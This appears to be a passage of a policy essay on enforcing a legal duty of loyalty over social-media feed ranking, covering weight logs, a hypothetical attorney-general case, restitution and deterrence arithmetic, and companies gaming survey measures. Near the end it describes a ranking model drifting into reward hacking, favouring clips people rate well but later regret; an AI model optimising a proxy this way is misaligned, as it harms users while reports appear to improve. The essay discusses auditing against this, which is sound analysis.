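The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* notes that some critics expect a loyalty duty to be ineffective because violations are hard to detect. Hartzog and Richards reply that the duty would set substantive limits on what companies do with data. That is true, but a limit is of little use if nobody can tell when a company has crossed it. Users can't compare their feeds with other people's or with what different weights would have shown them, so a court would need the company's own records to identify a violation.

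| Record | What it should contain | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weight log | Old and new values, dates and reasons, including weights that apply only in training | When the score changed, and why |
| Launch file | Every measure from each test, and the versions the company rejected | Which measure prevailed when they disagreed |
| Survey file | Wording, sampling, response rates, accuracy by group, and discarded questions | Whether the evidence about users is sound |
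| Independent audit | A rerun of stored rankings without the disputed term | Whether the records match the live feed, and what the term does |

The launch file is probably the most revealing. Facebook came close to stating its priorities outright when it wrote, in a memo about posts that were "bad for the world", that the results were good except for a drop in sessions. The survey file should include discarded questions because a company could otherwise test twenty and report only the most flattering.

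The model statute includes some of the checks this would require. An executive at a large company would have to certify to the attorney general every year that the company has adequate internal controls. The attorney general could also make rules to ensure that audits of loyalty assessments are thorough and independent. In the Schwab settlement, the independent consultant's job was to review policies on disclosure, advertising and marketing. An auditor of a feed would also need access to the live ranking system, because a company with excellent policies can still score content in a way that breaches its duty of loyalty.

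### From complaint to finding

Suppose our platform raised its comment weight from 1 to 4 in January. For our user, this changed the order of the three clips from A, B, C to A, C, B. If he watches the top two, the average chance that a clip is worth his time fell from 55% to 45%. Suppose 30% of users are like him, another 10% prefer the friend's news to the cooking lesson and gained 10 points, and the change made no difference to anyone else. The overall average then fell by 2 points.

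The company launched the change after a two-week test that measured time spent but did not include a survey. In June it surveyed users in a holdout group that still had the old weight, and found the 2-point loss. Detecting a difference that small takes about 9,700 answers per group, which a large platform can collect. A second survey in September confirmed it. Engineers proposed going back to the old weight, but managers refused. At the end of the following June, the state's attorney general sues under the model statute and obtains the launch file, which contains these four tests:

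| Proposed change | Time spent | Share of clips worth the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the comment weight to 1 | −1.2% | +2.0 points | Rejected |
| Add predicted survey answers with a weight of 2 | −2.5% | +6.0 points | Rejected |
| Autoplay more clips | +0.8% | −0.7 points | Launched |
| Load clips faster | +0.5% | +0.4 points | Launched |

All four decisions followed time spent, but only the last one also agreed with the survey. Four decisions made by coin toss would all match time spent one time in sixteen, so the pattern is only suggestive. A platform that ran hundreds of tests a year would leave much clearer evidence.

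The baseline is the holdout, which has the same feed with the old weight. Time that users regret spending on the feed is part of what they exposed to the company, and under the statute, attention capture counts as a loss. If the higher weight brought in an extra $500,000 a month from advertising, the company gained while users as a whole lost, so it matters little here that the statute doesn't define a "disproportionate" share.

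Until June, the company did not know about the loss. Launching without a survey was arguably careless, but it is weak evidence of betrayal. After September the company had no such excuse. If the court gives it until the end of October to restore the old weight, the breach lasts eight months and the company owes $4 million in restitution. Under a strict reading of the statute, what the company knew would be irrelevant, so the breach would cover all 18 months and restitution would rise to $9 million.

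The benefit to 10% of users gives the company a good reason to let those users keep the higher weight, but a poor reason to impose it on everybody.

Even if the attorney general wins, restoring the old weight only moves the cooking lesson back to second place, and the outrage clip stays on top. To move the outrage clip, the attorney general would have to challenge the company's refusal to add the survey prediction. Adding it would have put the clips in the order B, C, A.

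That claim is weaker, because a duty not to betray users does not require a company to adopt every improvement it finds. The attorney general would have to show that the existing score left users worse off than a fair baseline, perhaps with evidence that people who saw fewer outrage clips slept better. The rejected test would help by proving that the company knew of a feed its users valued more, but a court could reasonably find no breach.

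### Remedies that deter

Restitution may not deter a company that doubts it will face a case. If a breach earns $4 million and regulators catch one in four such breaches, the company can expect to repay only $1 million per breach on average. To make the breach unprofitable on average, the company's total payment when caught would have to exceed $16 million.

In the Schwab settlement, about $52 million of the $187 million was disgorgement (repayment of gains) and interest, and the other $135 million was a civil penalty. If Schwab gained roughly $52 million, the total was about 3.6 times its gain. At that ratio, similar conduct would be unprofitable if regulators caught more than about 28% of it.

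The model statute lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, injunctions and restitution. Users can seek injunctions too, but they must first give the company 30 days to fix the problem. Our platform could restore the old weight within that time and raise it again a month later. An injunction should therefore require a weight log and repeat audits as well as the new setting. It should not set the weight permanently, because the right value may change as the product does.

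### Will the process become paperwork?

Once a company has decided to launch a product, a product manager can fill in a loyalty assessment in twenty minutes without affecting that decision. Richards and colleagues accept that companies often weaken procedural rules, but they still include assessments and privacy officers in their statute because they think procedures can support prohibitions that have force of their own. Hartzog and Richards similarly argue that loyalty prioritizes human values over "potentially empty formalism".

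This is a fair defence of the general duty, but it does less to show that assessments will be honest. *Estate of Collins* suggests a better answer. The trustees had a financial statement but had not insisted on an audited one, and the court did not excuse them. A court could likewise disregard an assessment that had no chance of changing the company's decision.

A regulator could also ask how many assessments had stopped or altered a launch. If none of 200 had, all the launches may have been justified, but an auditor could reasonably pick ten assessments at random and repeat the analysis from the raw data. If the data is missing, a court could presume that it would have hurt the company's case.

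### Will companies game the measure?

Once "worth the time" answers determine whether a company has complied, it has a reason to improve those answers by any available means. It could soften the question's wording, survey its most loyal users, or ask only after especially good clips. The ranking model might also learn to favour clips that people rate highly right away but regret an hour later, even if nobody intended it to. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and Benthall and Shekman think the duty of care may come to require designers to prevent it.

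Writing a single measure into a statute could repeat the mistake of the old lists of approved investments. A regulator could instead let the company choose the measure it trains on and have an independent auditor judge the feed by a different one. For example, if the company trains on users' answers about whether the feed was "worth the time", the auditor could ask users the next morning whether they wish they had spent less time on the app. If the company's measure rises for a year while the auditor's stays flat, the company has probably become better at getting good answers to its own question without improving the feed.

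Using several measures also helps, for the same reason that trustees diversify. If three measures have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.3, the error in their average is about 27% smaller than the error in any one of them. If the correlation is 0.9, as it might be for three similar questions in one survey, the reduction is only about 3%. A survey, a complaint rate and a follow-up with people who have left the app would therefore work better together than three versions of the same question.

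Using three different measures works better against honest error than against deliberate gaming, because a determined company can study all three. But the general duty would still apply. If the company's own files showed that its scores were improving while its users were worse off, it would know that its proxy was harming them and would have to stop using it.
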